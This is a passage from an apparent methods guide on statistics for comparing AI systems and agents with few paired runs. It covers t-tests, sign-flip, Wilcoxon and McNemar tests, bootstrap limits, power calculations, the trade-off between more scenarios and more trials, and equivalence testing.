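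Hardy and colleagues analyzed results from 22 agent benchmarks and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each benchmark's rankings would hold up under new conditions. Rankings of complete systems scored between 0.935 and 0.994, but rankings of the underlying models scored between 0.148 and 0.841. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised a model ranking's score by at most 0.097. The main data set had only two or three scaffolds per benchmark.

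Comparisons of training methods have a similar problem. One training run may produce an unusually good or bad agent, and testing that agent on thousands of questions can't show how the next run would turn out. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore trained agents with eight seeds per method and tested the eight paired differences between methods. Their confidence intervals also account for questions that share a source.

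### Choosing the analysis

The right analysis for ten pairs depends on the design that produced them. With one trial per scenario, the evaluator can't separate noise from scenario variation but doesn't need to, because each difference already includes both in the right proportions. If all ten pairs come from a single scenario, pairing independent trials by number would halve the degrees of freedom for no expected gain. Welch's test, a two-sample t-test that allows the systems to have different amounts of noise, is a better choice in that case.

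| Design | Analysis | Independent observations | Result applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten scenarios, one trial each | Paired t-test | Ten scenarios | Scenarios of this kind |
| One scenario, ten independent trials | Unpaired Welch test | Ten runs per system | That scenario only |
| One scenario, ten trials with shared randomness | Paired t-test | Ten pairs | That scenario only |
| Several scenarios, several trials each | Average within scenarios, then a paired t-test; or a mixed model of both levels | The scenarios | Scenarios of this kind |
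| The same, when the scenarios are the whole target | Test based on run-to-run noise only | The runs within each scenario | Those scenarios only |

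## Scores that are skewed, bounded or pass-or-fail

The paired t-test assumes that the differences are independent and roughly normal. Averaging within scenarios deals with independence, but normality is hard to check with only ten values.

Suppose X usually beats Y by about 3 points, with a standard deviation of 2, but in 5% of pairs X breaks down and trails by 57. The average difference is 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 57 = 0, so neither system is better on average. Ten pairs have about a 60% chance of including no breakdown (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). When that happens, X's lead is nearly always statistically significant in a t-test, so the false-positive rate is about 59% instead of 5%. A normality test wouldn't reveal the problem, because those ten differences do follow a normal curve, so the evaluator would need other evidence about how X fails.

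### How AI scores break the assumption

AI scores depart from a bell curve in several ways, including rare collapses. Many scales have a ceiling, so two good systems may both score 100 on an easy scenario, which makes the difference exactly zero. Jarmak points out that agents' scores may also split between complete success and early failure. If the score is pass or fail, a difference can only be 1, 0 or −1.

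The formula does not work well for some of these patterns. If X leads by exactly 5 points in all ten pairs, *s* is zero and *t* is 5/0, which is undefined, even though the results consistently favour X. If nine pairs tie and X wins the tenth, *t* is exactly 1 whether X wins by one point or by a hundred, because the mean difference and its standard error are both one-tenth of the winning margin.

One extreme value can also hide a lead. In the earlier example, Y crashed and scored 0 in scenario 4, which raised X's average lead from 4.9 to 7.7 but raised *s* proportionally more, from 5.3 to 12.3. If the ten pairs count as independent, *t* falls from 2.95 to 1.99 and the p-value rises from 0.016 to 0.08, so the evidence that X is ahead is weaker even though Y did worse.

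### How badly skew affects the t-test

Sidney Siegel, the author of an influential textbook on tests that don't assume a normal distribution, thought small samples always needed such tests. With samples as small as six, Siegel wrote in 1957, "there is no alternative to using a nonparametric statistical test" unless the researcher knows the exact distribution. De Winter (2013), in *Using the Student's t-test with extremely small sample sizes*, checked this advice by simulating 100,000 experiments for each condition. With no true difference and a nominal level of 5%, the false-positive rates were:

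| Data | Sample size (per group) | One-sample test | Two-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Normal | 3 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Normal | 5 | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Strongly skewed | 3 | 15.3% | 3.4% |
| Strongly skewed | 15 | 13.9% | not reported |

A small sample alone did not raise the one-sample test's false-positive rate, but strong skew tripled it, and increasing the sample size from 3 to 15 barely helped. In the skewed distribution, most values lie slightly below the mean and a few lie far above it. A small sample often misses the high values, so it underestimates both the mean and the spread. In the breakdown example the rare values are low, so a small sample that misses them overestimates the mean and still underestimates the spread.

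The paired t-test is a one-sample test on the differences, so the relevant figure is 15.3%, not 3.4%. But that figure applies only if the differences are strongly skewed, and subtraction often removes skew. Suppose each system's score is the scenario's shared difficulty plus independent noise. Subtracting the scores cancels the difficulty, however skewed it is. Skewness depends on the average cubed deviation from the mean, which for the difference equals the value for X's noise minus the value for Y's. If those two values are equal, the difference has no skew. The same cancellation protects the two-sample test in the table, because both groups came from the same distribution.

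The protection fails when only one system is prone to collapse. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) simulated unpaired comparisons between a normal distribution and a skewed one with twice the standard deviation. The t-tests' false-positive rate was about 10%, even with large samples. They recommend a stricter threshold, such as 0.01, when in doubt. A stricter threshold like that would not fix the breakdown example, where the p-values are usually far below 0.01.

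### Flipping the signs

The *sign-flip test* replaces the normal curve with a count. If the two systems are equivalent, chance decides which one gets which score in a pair, so a difference of 8 could just as easily have been −8. The evaluator therefore takes these steps:

1. Add up the observed differences.
2. Recalculate the total for every possible combination of plus and minus signs.
3. Find the share of combinations, including the observed one, whose total is at least as far from zero as the observed total. This share is the p-value.

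The ten differences in the invented data add up to 49, and there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to assign them signs. If all ten were positive, the total would be 53. The total is therefore at least 49 only when the negative differences add up to no more than 2 in size, which happens in 11 combinations. Another 11 give a total of −49 or lower, so the p-value is 22/1,024, or 0.021.

That calculation wrongly treats the ten pairs as independent. For a claim about scenarios of this kind, the evaluator should flip the signs of the five scenario averages, which are 7, 4.5, 0, 13 and 0. Flipping a zero changes nothing, so only three signs matter. Of their eight combinations, two are at least as extreme as the observed one, which gives a p-value of 2/8 = 0.25. The t-test on the same averages gave 0.11.

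Recent agent benchmarks flip related results together for the same reason. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test of how software agents manage their memory, repeats each of 60 scenarios with three seeds and flips all three results together. *FDE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can configure software environments, groups its tasks into 14 families and flips whole families. Of the 16,384 possible combinations of flips, 24 gave a difference at least as extreme as the one observed between Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the p-value is 0.0015.

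The sign-flip test needs symmetry but not a bell curve. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, states that either the two scores in a pair must be exchangeable or the differences must be independent and symmetric about zero. Equal averages are not enough. In the breakdown example, the averages are equal but the differences are far from symmetric, so the sign-flip test fails about as badly as the t-test. When X doesn't break down, it usually wins nearly every pair, and the p-value is close to its minimum.

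*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) notes that bounded scores and ties cause no trouble for the sign-flip test. If X leads by exactly 5 points in all ten pairs, the t-test can't be computed because the differences don't vary, but the sign-flip test gives a p-value of 0.002.

*Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) shows that the exact sign-flip test keeps false positives at or below the chosen level for any number of pairs, provided that the symmetry holds. It traces the test to a 1935 book by the statistician R. A. Fisher. Colas and colleagues advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per system, but the version they tested shuffles system labels among unpaired runs. With two runs per system, it reported a significant difference in 30% of simulations where the true difference was small. An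 exact version could never report one with so few runs, because four runs can be divided into two groups of two in only six ways, which makes the smallest possible p-value 2/6. Their code probably counted ties with the observed result as less extreme.

### Using ranks instead of sizes

*Wilcoxon's signed-rank test* works the same way but first replaces the size of each difference with its rank. The smallest nonzero difference gets rank 1, ties share their average rank, and each rank keeps the sign of its difference. The evaluator then compares the total of the negative ranks with the totals that random signs would produce. In the invented data, the two negative differences tie with two positive ones for the lowest four ranks, so each gets rank 2.5 and the negative ranks total 5. Of the 1,024 combinations of signs, 24 are at least as lopsided, which gives a p-value of 0.023.

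| Test | Ten pairs, treated as independent | The same, with Y's crash scored as 0 | Five scenario averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test | 0.016 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Sign-flip | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0.25 |
| Wilcoxon | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.25 |

Y's crash raises the t-test's p-value fivefold but doesn't change the p-values of the other two tests. Whether the analysis uses ten pairs or five scenarios matters more than which test it uses.

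Arawjo recommends Wilcoxon's test for numeric scores, based on simulations of small AI evaluations. But the test gives a crash that loses 40 points the same rank as one that loses 400, so it is a poor guide when the size of rare failures matters. It also assumes that the paired differences are symmetric. Ranks can mislead in the related Mann–Whitney test too, which is for unpaired scores. When Colas and colleagues used it to compare a skewed distribution with a symmetric one, the false-positive rate rose with the sample size.

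*Code-Anchored Review Feedback* uses Wilcoxon's test only to check whether a sign-flip result holds under different assumptions. This is a sensible use of a second test, as long as the evaluator names the main test in advance.

### The smallest p-value a design can produce

A sign-flip test on *n* pairs can't give a two-sided p-value below 2/2ⁿ, because the observed set of signs and its exact opposite always count toward the p-value. Wilcoxon's test has the same limit. With few pairs, this minimum can make a significant result impossible, especially after Holm's correction for several tests.

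| Pairs | Smallest p-value | Most tests for which it survives Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | none |
| 6 | 0.031 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.016 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 6 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 25 |

Five scenarios are therefore too few for a two-sided sign-flip test to reach significance at the 5% level, however large and consistent X's lead. A one-sided test could reach 1/32, or 0.031, but an evaluator could use it only after choosing the direction beforehand. The t-test has no such minimum and can produce a very small p-value if the five values are close together, but it assumes a normal distribution, which five values are too few to confirm.

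Meng and colleagues compared training methods using six sign-flip tests, with eight seeds per method. In the four main comparisons, their method won with all eight seeds, so each p-value was the smallest possible, 2/256 = 0.0078. Holm's correction for six tests requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/6 = 0.0083, which these results only just meet. With seven seeds, the smallest possible p-value would have been 0.016, so no test could have passed.

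The four p-values were identical even though the gains ranged from 3.9 to 5.8 percentage points. Once a p-value reaches its minimum, a larger gain can't lower it further, so readers should look at the estimated gains and their intervals.

The other two tests compared the methods after a single training update. On one task, the new method won with six of eight seeds, and the p-value was 0.33. On the other, it won with only five, but the p-value was lower, at 0.11. The test accounts for the size of each win as well as the number of wins, and the average gain was three times as large on the second task.

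### Pass-or-fail scores

When each run either passes or fails, the usual choice is *McNemar's test*, which ignores the pairs where both systems get the same result. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks. Two methods both succeed on seven and both fail on four. On the other nine, only the new method succeeds on eight and only the other method succeeds on one. If the methods were equally good, each of these nine disagreements would be like a fair coin toss. The chance of at least eight heads in nine tosses is 10/512, and doubling it to count a difference in either direction gives a p-value of 0.039.

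*Instability Floors* (2026), a study of fairness in clinical AI agents, explains why the coin is fair. If both systems pass a case with probability *p*, the chance that only the first passes is *p*(1 − *p*), and so is the chance that only the second passes. When each scenario is an independent draw with one trial, the systems only need equal success rates overall, because differences of 1 and −1 average to zero only if they are equally common. Differences in numeric scores may be asymmetric even when they average to zero.

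McNemar's exact test is the sign-flip test applied to these differences. Some software uses an approximation instead, but *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) advises against the approximation when there are fewer than about 25 disagreements, which is always the case with ten pairs.

With ten pass-or-fail pairs, a system that loses none must win at least six for a significant result, where a win means that it passes and the other system fails. A 6–0 split gives a p-value of 2/64 = 0.031, while 5–0 gives 0.0625. A system that loses one pair needs eight wins, and if it loses two, no split is significant. A 6–0 split means the success rates differ by 60 percentage points, for example 90% against 30%.

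This limit affected the results of *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), which tested whether AI judges and human judges noticed faults in the same audio clips. An unpaired method found differences in seven of 48 conditions, each with at most eight clips. McNemar's exact test confirmed only two, both with 8–0 splits. In three of the others, all five disagreements went in the same direction, but five are too few for significance. Even the 8–0 splits would fail Holm's correction for 48 tests, where the first threshold is about 0.001.

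McNemar's exact test is conservative on pass-or-fail data, and the t-test gives fewer false positives than its low p-values might suggest. With a 4–0 split in ten pairs, the t-test gives a p-value of 0.037 and McNemar's test gives 0.125. But suppose two systems have the same chance of success on every scenario, and their results are independent. Counting all possible splits of ten pairs then shows that the t-test's false-positive rate never exceeds about 5.3%, while that of McNemar's exact test stays below 1%. Arawjo recommends the *mid-p* version of McNemar's test as a compromise. It counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the p-value to 0.031 for a 5–0 split and 0.0625 for a 4–0 split.

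Confidence intervals are a bigger problem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, criticize the common interval of 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. This interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which states that averages of many independent values are approximately normal. In 80,000 simulated sets of pass-or-fail results, with 3 to 100 questions each, these intervals missed the true value far too often when there were few questions. The same was true when two models answered the same questions.

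They criticize intervals based on the normal curve, not Student's t distribution, whose larger cut-off for small samples corrects part of the error. Their results are therefore compatible with De Winter's for normal data. But no cut-off can widen an interval whose standard error is zero. Suppose X passes and Y fails on 8% of scenarios, Y passes and X fails on 2%, and they get the same result on the rest. In about 35% of comparisons with ten scenarios (0.9¹⁰), the systems will agree on every scenario. The interval then runs from 0 to 0 and misses X's true lead of 6 percentage points.

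Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for paired results. In Arawjo's newer simulations, a simpler method by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and fewer false positives. This method adds two imaginary pairs before calculating the interval, one in which only the first system passes and one in which only the second does. If the two systems get the same result as each other on all ten real pairs, the interval is −23 to 23 percentage points, which is more honest to report than zero. Arawjo's recommendations cover samples of 15 to 100, so applying them to ten pairs is an extrapolation.

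McNemar's test assumes one trial per scenario. If the evaluator runs several trials per scenario, they can average the pass-or-fail differences within each scenario and run a sign-flip test on the averages.

### Why the bootstrap needs more data

The *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data. The evaluator draws ten differences at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and records their average. After doing this thousands of times, the evaluator uses the middle 95% of the averages as a confidence interval. The method requires no formula for the distribution, so it is attractive for unusual scores.

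The bootstrap's weakness is that it treats the sample as the whole distribution, so the resampled differences can't include a collapse that didn't occur in the original ten. The interval is also too narrow for ordinary data, because the basic method effectively divides by *n* instead of *n* − 1 when estimating the variance and doesn't use the larger cut-off from Student's distribution. For roughly normal data, the interval is about 18% narrower than the t interval with ten pairs and 37% narrower with five.

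The five scenario averages in the invented data have 3,125 possible resamples. The middle 95% of the resample averages runs from 0.9 to 9.2, which excludes zero and makes X's lead look significant. But the t interval, from −1.85 to 11.65, includes zero, and the sign-flip p-value is 0.25.

Reinforcement learning researchers ran into this problem years ago because training runs are expensive. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared random groups of runs of one algorithm, so any significant difference was a false positive. With fewer than ten runs per group, the bootstrap's false-positive rate was about 10%. In one example with five runs per group, the bootstrap interval for the difference was 259 to 1,564 points, even though both groups came from the same algorithm. Welch's t-test also gave a false positive in that example (p = 0.031), but its overall rate was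 closer to 5%. The researchers advised against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs, and raised that minimum to 50 in their 2019 guide.

Arawjo's simulations support the stricter advice. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly every setting, and for paired pass-or-fail results no version of the bootstrap reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. The smooth bootstrap reached 95% coverage for numeric scores, but its intervals became too wide as the sample grew.

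*When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) uses a bootstrap interval and a sign-flip test, and claims an improvement only if both support it. This rule is deliberately strict. With five scenarios, it can never support a claim at the 5% level, because the smallest possible sign-flip p-value is 0.0625.

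## How large a difference ten pairs can detect or rule out

In the invented data, X leads by 4.9 points, but the t-test on the five scenario averages gives a p-value of 0.11. Either X is no better in general, or the comparison was too small to show that it is. If X's true lead were 4.9 points and the standard deviation of the scenario averages were 5.44, as in this sample, a test on five scenarios would find a significant lead only about a third of the time. An evaluator should do this calculation before the runs, while they can still change the design.

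### Power for a paired test

The power of a paired test depends on the number of pairs and the standardized difference *d*, which is the true mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the paired differences. With ten pairs and *d* = 1, the calculation goes as follows:

1. If the systems were equally good, *t* would be centered on zero and would fall beyond ±2.262 in 5% of comparisons.
2. With *d* = 1, the true mean difference is *d*√*n* = √10 = 3.16 standard errors above zero.
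3. The distribution of *t* doesn't simply move up by 3.16. Dividing by an estimated standard deviation also makes it wider and skews it to the right. The result is the *noncentral t distribution*, here with 9 degrees of freedom and a noncentrality of 3.16.
4. About 80% of this distribution lies above 2.262, so the power is 80%.

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means missing a real difference one time in five. The table shows the difference that a test at the 5% level detects 80% of the time. A standard deviation of 5 is close to that of the ten invented differences, and 12 is close to their standard deviation when Y's crash counts as a score of 0.

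| Pairs | Standardized difference | In points, if *s* = 5 | In points, if *s* = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 | 16 | 39 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 8.4 | 20 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 12 |
| 20 | 0.66 | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| 34 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.9 |

Ten independent pairs can therefore find a difference about as large as the typical scatter between pairs. Finding half of that takes 34 pairs.

Many planning formulas use the normal curve instead, which understates the detectable difference when samples are small. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports both calculations for an experiment in which models revised their own control code. The 27 before-and-after differences had a standard deviation of 11.92 points. The detectable change is 6.7 points using the noncentral t distribution and 6.4 using the normal curve, so the error is small with 27 pairs. With three pairs, the normal curve would give a detectable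 standardized difference of 1.6, when the noncentral t distribution gives 3.3.

The cost rises quickly. In the same study, detecting a change of about 3 points would take 126 sequences of revisions, at an estimated cost of about $85,000.

The standard deviation is also hard to know in advance. If the ten invented differences were independent, their standard deviation of 5.26 would have a 95% interval of 3.6 to 9.6. The difference that ten new pairs could detect would then be anywhere from 3.6 to 9.6 points.

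Colas and colleagues warn that small pilot studies underestimate the standard deviation on average, so researchers plan too few runs. In one of their examples, a comparison needs 17 runs per algorithm, but a five-run pilot could easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, which would lead researchers to plan only seven. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and more runs in the main study than the formula gives. An evaluator who can run only ten pairs can't follow this advice, but can calculate the power for a low and a high guess of *s*.

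Planning for the difference that the pilot showed is also risky. Colas and colleagues do this in a worked example, where five runs per algorithm gave a difference of 1,382 points and a p-value of 0.1. They calculated that ten runs would detect a difference of that size about 80% of the time, and the larger test gave a significant result. But a difference measured in five runs is very uncertain, so it is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would change the decision.

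### Why significant leads are often too large

With ten pairs, a result is significant only if the observed standardized difference is above 2.262/√10 = 0.72. If the true standardized difference is 0.5, the test will detect it about 29% of the time, and whenever it does, the observed difference will be too large.

The lead in points is nearly always too large as well. If the true lead is 2.5 points and the standard deviation is 5, the leads that reach significance average about 4.2 points, two-thirds more than the truth. (A few are below 2.5, because an unusually small *s* can make even a modest lead significant.)

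The exaggeration comes from selecting the significant results, for example by announcing only the prompt changes that "worked". The test is not biased if the evaluator reports every result. Developers who try many small improvements with ten pairs each will miss most of the real ones and overestimate the ones they detect. Jarmak cites *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) for evidence of both low power and exaggerated effects on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

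More power reduces the exaggeration, because a significant result then no longer requires a sample that overstates the difference. If the budget is fixed, the evaluator can report the confidence interval whatever the p-value is, and repeat a surprising result on new scenarios before relying on its size.

### How many runs coding agents needed

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much a benchmark score changes between full passes. They combined three models with two scaffolds and ran each combination at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0, which made twelve configurations. Each configuration completed ten passes over the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs.

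The gap between a configuration's best and worst pass ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent averaged 31.4%, with passes ranging from 28.8% to 32.4%. The standard deviation between a configuration's passes ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median standard deviation, two equally good agents that each complete one pass will differ by 3 points or more about 16% of the time.

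The researchers then calculated how many passes each agent needs for 80% power at the 5% level:

| True improvement | SD of 0.7 points | SD of 1.5 points | SD of 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Their formula is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD²/difference², or about 16 × SD²/difference². It treats the two agents' passes as unpaired, which loses nothing here because every pass covers the same 500 tasks, so differences in task difficulty don't add to the variation between passes.

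The formula uses the normal curve, however, so the smallest numbers in the table are too low. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a t-test needs ten passes per agent instead of nine to detect 2 points. With two passes per agent, its power to detect 5 points is about 45%, not 80%. With one pass each, the test cannot estimate the variation between passes.

Ten matched pairs are too few to detect a 2-point difference. They give only ten runs per agent, whereas ten passes over 500 tasks give 5,000. If two agents each solve 31% of tasks, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of about 0.7 points after ten passes, though that figure applies only to those 500 tasks. After ten matched pairs on different tasks, the standard error is about 21 points if the agents' results are uncorrelated, and somewhat less if they tend to succeed on the same tasks.

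A team testing agents on a single task of its own is closer to the ten-pair case. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave coding agents a working program that predicts flight delays and let them run up to 40 experiments to improve it. They scored each final program on a million flights the agents hadn't seen. The score was the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one.

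Three agents, each combined with two models, completed 52 runs per combination. Among the runs that followed the task's rules, the six averages differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of the same combination.

The researchers also tested how reliable a comparison of three runs each would have been. They compared the average of every possible set of three runs from one combination with the average of every possible set from another that used the same model. The weaker combination had the better average in 28–44% of these comparisons, depending on the pair. By the approximate formula above, detecting the largest difference among all six combinations would take about 20 runs of each, and detecting the largest difference between two agents using the same model would take about 66 runs of each.

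These estimates are probably too low, as the researchers acknowledge, because they chose the widest gaps after seeing the data, and gaps chosen that way tend to be exaggerated. But they also ran a comparison planned in advance, between a model and a larger one from the same family. The larger model scored 0.0091 higher on average, and detecting a gap of that size would take about 21 runs of each. With one run of each, the smaller model would score higher 28% of the time.

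More runs of this task would still provide little evidence about other data. When the researchers scored the same programs on flights from the following year, the gap between the highest and lowest of the six averages shrank from 0.0095 to 0.0021. The variation between runs shrank less, to 0.0060, so detecting the 0.0021 gap would take about 130 runs of each combination.

A few runs are more useful for getting one good program than for ranking agents. Keeping the best rule-abiding program from three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, almost as much as switching to the larger model.

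### More scenarios or more trials?

Suppose the evaluator can afford twenty runs and wants to make a claim about scenarios in general. The variance formula (scenario variation divided by the number of scenarios, plus noise divided by the number of pairs) shows how best to use them. With the invented data's scenario variation of 21.7 and noise of 15.7, the options are:

| Design | Runs | Standard error | Lead found 80% of the time |
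|---|---|---|---|
| 5 scenarios, 2 trials | 20 | 2.43 | 9.1 points |
| 5 scenarios, 10 trials | 100 | 2.16 | 8.1 points |
| 5 scenarios, unlimited trials | – | 2.08 | 7.8 points |
| 10 scenarios, 1 trial | 20 | 1.93 | 6.1 points |
| 20 scenarios, 1 trial | 40 | 1.37 | 4.0 points |

Running ten scenarios once each is better than repeating five scenarios any number of times, because extra trials reduce only the noise. Using ten scenarios also raises the degrees of freedom from 4 to 9, which lowers the cut-off. For a fixed number of runs, one trial per scenario gives the smallest standard error, provided new scenarios take no effort to create.

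Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so repetition could remove little noise. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the noisiest. With five runs per problem, 12 of the 15 pairs of models adjacent in the ranking were still statistically indistinguishable.

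Those percentages apply to a single model's score. Repeating trials can help more in a matched comparison, because pairing has already removed the shared difficulty. In the invented data, running unlimited trials instead of one would narrow the interval for X's average by less than 2% and the interval for X's lead over Y by 24%.

Running more trials is the better choice in several situations, most clearly when the tested scenarios are the only ones of interest. Going from two to four trials of each of the five scenarios would lower the noise-only standard error from 1.25 to 0.89.

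Trials also win when scenarios are expensive. A new programming task may need an expert to write it and check the tests, while another run costs only computing time. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of trials per scenario from this cost ratio. Adapted to a matched comparison, their formula is:

Best number of trials = √[(noise × cost of a new scenario)/(scenario variation × cost of a matched pair)]

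With the invented data's variances, a second trial per scenario becomes worthwhile once a new scenario takes more resources than about 2.8 matched pairs. If it takes as many resources as 20 pairs, about four trials per scenario is best. A rough estimate of the resources is usually enough. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, if problems took ten times the resources assumed, using five runs per problem instead of the ideal 16 would widen the interval by only 1.3%.

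When noise is much larger than scenario variation, extra trials reduce the standard error almost as much as extra scenarios do. *AgentFairBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents discriminate between people, simulated this for matched sets of cases. With 12 sets and two repeats of each, the power to detect a standardized difference of 0.5 was 33%. A third repeat raised it to 48%, and doubling the number of sets raised it to 66%. The simulation assumes that averaging shrinks all the leftover variation, which is the most favorable case for repeats. In an example from Miller that Jarmak cites, collecting more answers per question lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

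Sometimes there are no more scenarios to add. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compared ways of spending a fixed number of model calls on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to add questions first and then, once all 200 were in use, add differently worded prompts. A plan that added only questions stopped improving at that point.

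Adding trials eventually stops helping too. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten models play each other at five strategy games, repeating each match 300 times. They calculated which differences between two models were detectable, treating the other eight models as a sample of opponents. The share of detectable differences hardly rose beyond about 150 repetitions. Most of the remaining uncertainty came from the choice of opponents, which corresponds to the choice of scenarios. Their formula uses the normal distribution, so with eight opponents it understates the smallest detectable difference by about 15%.

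The number of repetitions needed also varied widely between games. In a game where two firms choose how much to produce, 20 repetitions were enough to put 95% of model pairs in the same order as after 300. A game where players divide troops among battlefields required 200, because nearly all the models divided them evenly and so differed little.

A pilot with two or three trials of each scenario is useful even when new scenarios are easy to add, because the formulas above require separate estimates of noise and scenario variation. Measuring a system's reliability also requires repeated trials.

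### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "equal"

Evaluators often want to show that two systems perform the same, for example before replacing an expensive model with a cheaper one. A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show this. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that it can mean either that no meaningful difference exists or that the data were too few or too variable to reveal one. When two systems do differ, running fewer tests makes a p-value above 0.05 more likely, so it can't be treated as proof that they are equal.

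The mistake is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost all on the basis of a non-significant result. AI developers make the same mistake when they call a compressed model "near-lossless" because a test found no significant drop in accuracy. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) rejects this reasoning and requires evidence that any difference is smaller than a margin stated in advance.

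No test can show that two systems are exactly equal. *Comparing System Configurations* notes that two different designs almost certainly differ at least slightly, so it is more useful to ask whether the difference matters. An *equivalence margin*, fixed in advance, is the largest difference that would not matter in practice.

### Testing for equivalence

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided t-tests, and researchers often abbreviate it to TOST. With ten pairs and a margin of *m* points in either direction, the steps are:

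1. Add *m* to the mean difference and divide by the standard error. A result above 1.833 rules out that X is worse than Y by *m* or more.
2. Subtract *m* from the mean difference and divide by the standard error. A result below −1.833 rules out that X is better by *m* or more.
3. Conclude that the systems are equivalent within the margin only if both tests succeed.

The cut-off is 1.833 instead of 2.262 because each test is one-sided, with the whole 5% in one tail. The evaluator doesn't need Holm's correction, because both tests must succeed and the true difference can't be beyond both ends of the margin at once.

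The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. For the five scenario averages, that interval runs from −0.3 to 10.1 points. The evaluator could therefore claim equivalence only with a margin above 10.1 points, which few people would accept on a 100-point scale. The data show neither that X is better in general nor that the systems are equivalent.

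Ten pairs can't establish equivalence within a narrow margin, even if the observed difference is exactly zero. In that case, the 90% interval extends 1.833 × *s*/√10 = 0.58*s* to either side, so the margin must exceed 0.58*s*, which is 2.9 points when *s* = 5. The margin must exceed 0.95*s* with five pairs and 0.39*s* with twenty.

The observed difference will rarely be exactly zero, even if the systems are equally good. With ten pairs, the margin must be about 1.0*s* to give an 80% chance of showing that two truly equal systems are equivalent. This is also the size of difference that ten pairs can detect 80% of the time. According to Lakens's sample-size table, a margin of 0.5*s* requires about 35 pairs, and a margin of 0.2*s* (1 point if *s* = 5) requires about 215.

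Someone who wants to switch to a cheaper system may need only one of the two tests, since it doesn't matter if the cheaper system turns out to be better. With ten pairs, this lowers the margin needed for an 80% chance of success from about 1.0*s* to 0.85*s*.

A result can be both significant and equivalent. For the company that cares only about the five tested scenarios, X's lead is significant, with a 90% interval from 2.6 to 7.2 points. If the company had decided beforehand that a difference below 8 points doesn't matter, it could conclude that X is better but not by enough to matter. If it had set that margin at 2 points instead, it could conclude from the same interval that X's lead does matter.

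In a comparison by Bjarnason and colleagues that took 10,000 runs, one agent solved 63.5% of 500 tasks at its recommended temperature and 63.8% at temperature 0, a difference they report as not significant. Their standard deviations give a 90% interval for the change of −0.8 to 1.4 points, which supports equivalence within 2 points on those tasks, but not within 1 point.

Much smaller samples can be enough if the paired differences vary little. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) used ten paired differences, one per model, to compare two ways of reading information from a model's internal activity. With a margin of 0.03 on a correlation scale, the test could succeed only if the standard deviation of the differences was below about 0.052.

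*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports equivalence within 5 percentage points from only three paired runs, which requires a standard deviation below about 3 points. The researchers warn that the variation between their runs came from the server, not from independent sampling, so the runs may have been too similar to show the real uncertainty. They also acknowledge that a finding of equivalence didn't fully exclude the effect they were trying to rule out, because their margin was as large as that effect.

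There is no general rule for choosing the margin. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what difference would change a decision, and recommend stating and justifying the answer. When there is no practical or theoretical basis for a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest difference that the study has enough power to detect. With ten pairs, this would set the margin at about one standard deviation, so a noisier comparison would get a wider margin. That may be reasonable in basic research, but it makes little sense for someone choosing between two AI systems, because the harm from picking the worse one doesn't depend on how noisy the test was.

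## What ten runs show about reliability

A narrow confidence interval for the average difference doesn't show how often the system will fail, how much its results will vary or how bad a failure could be, all of which a user wants to know. Ten runs provide some information about each, but usually less than people assume.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

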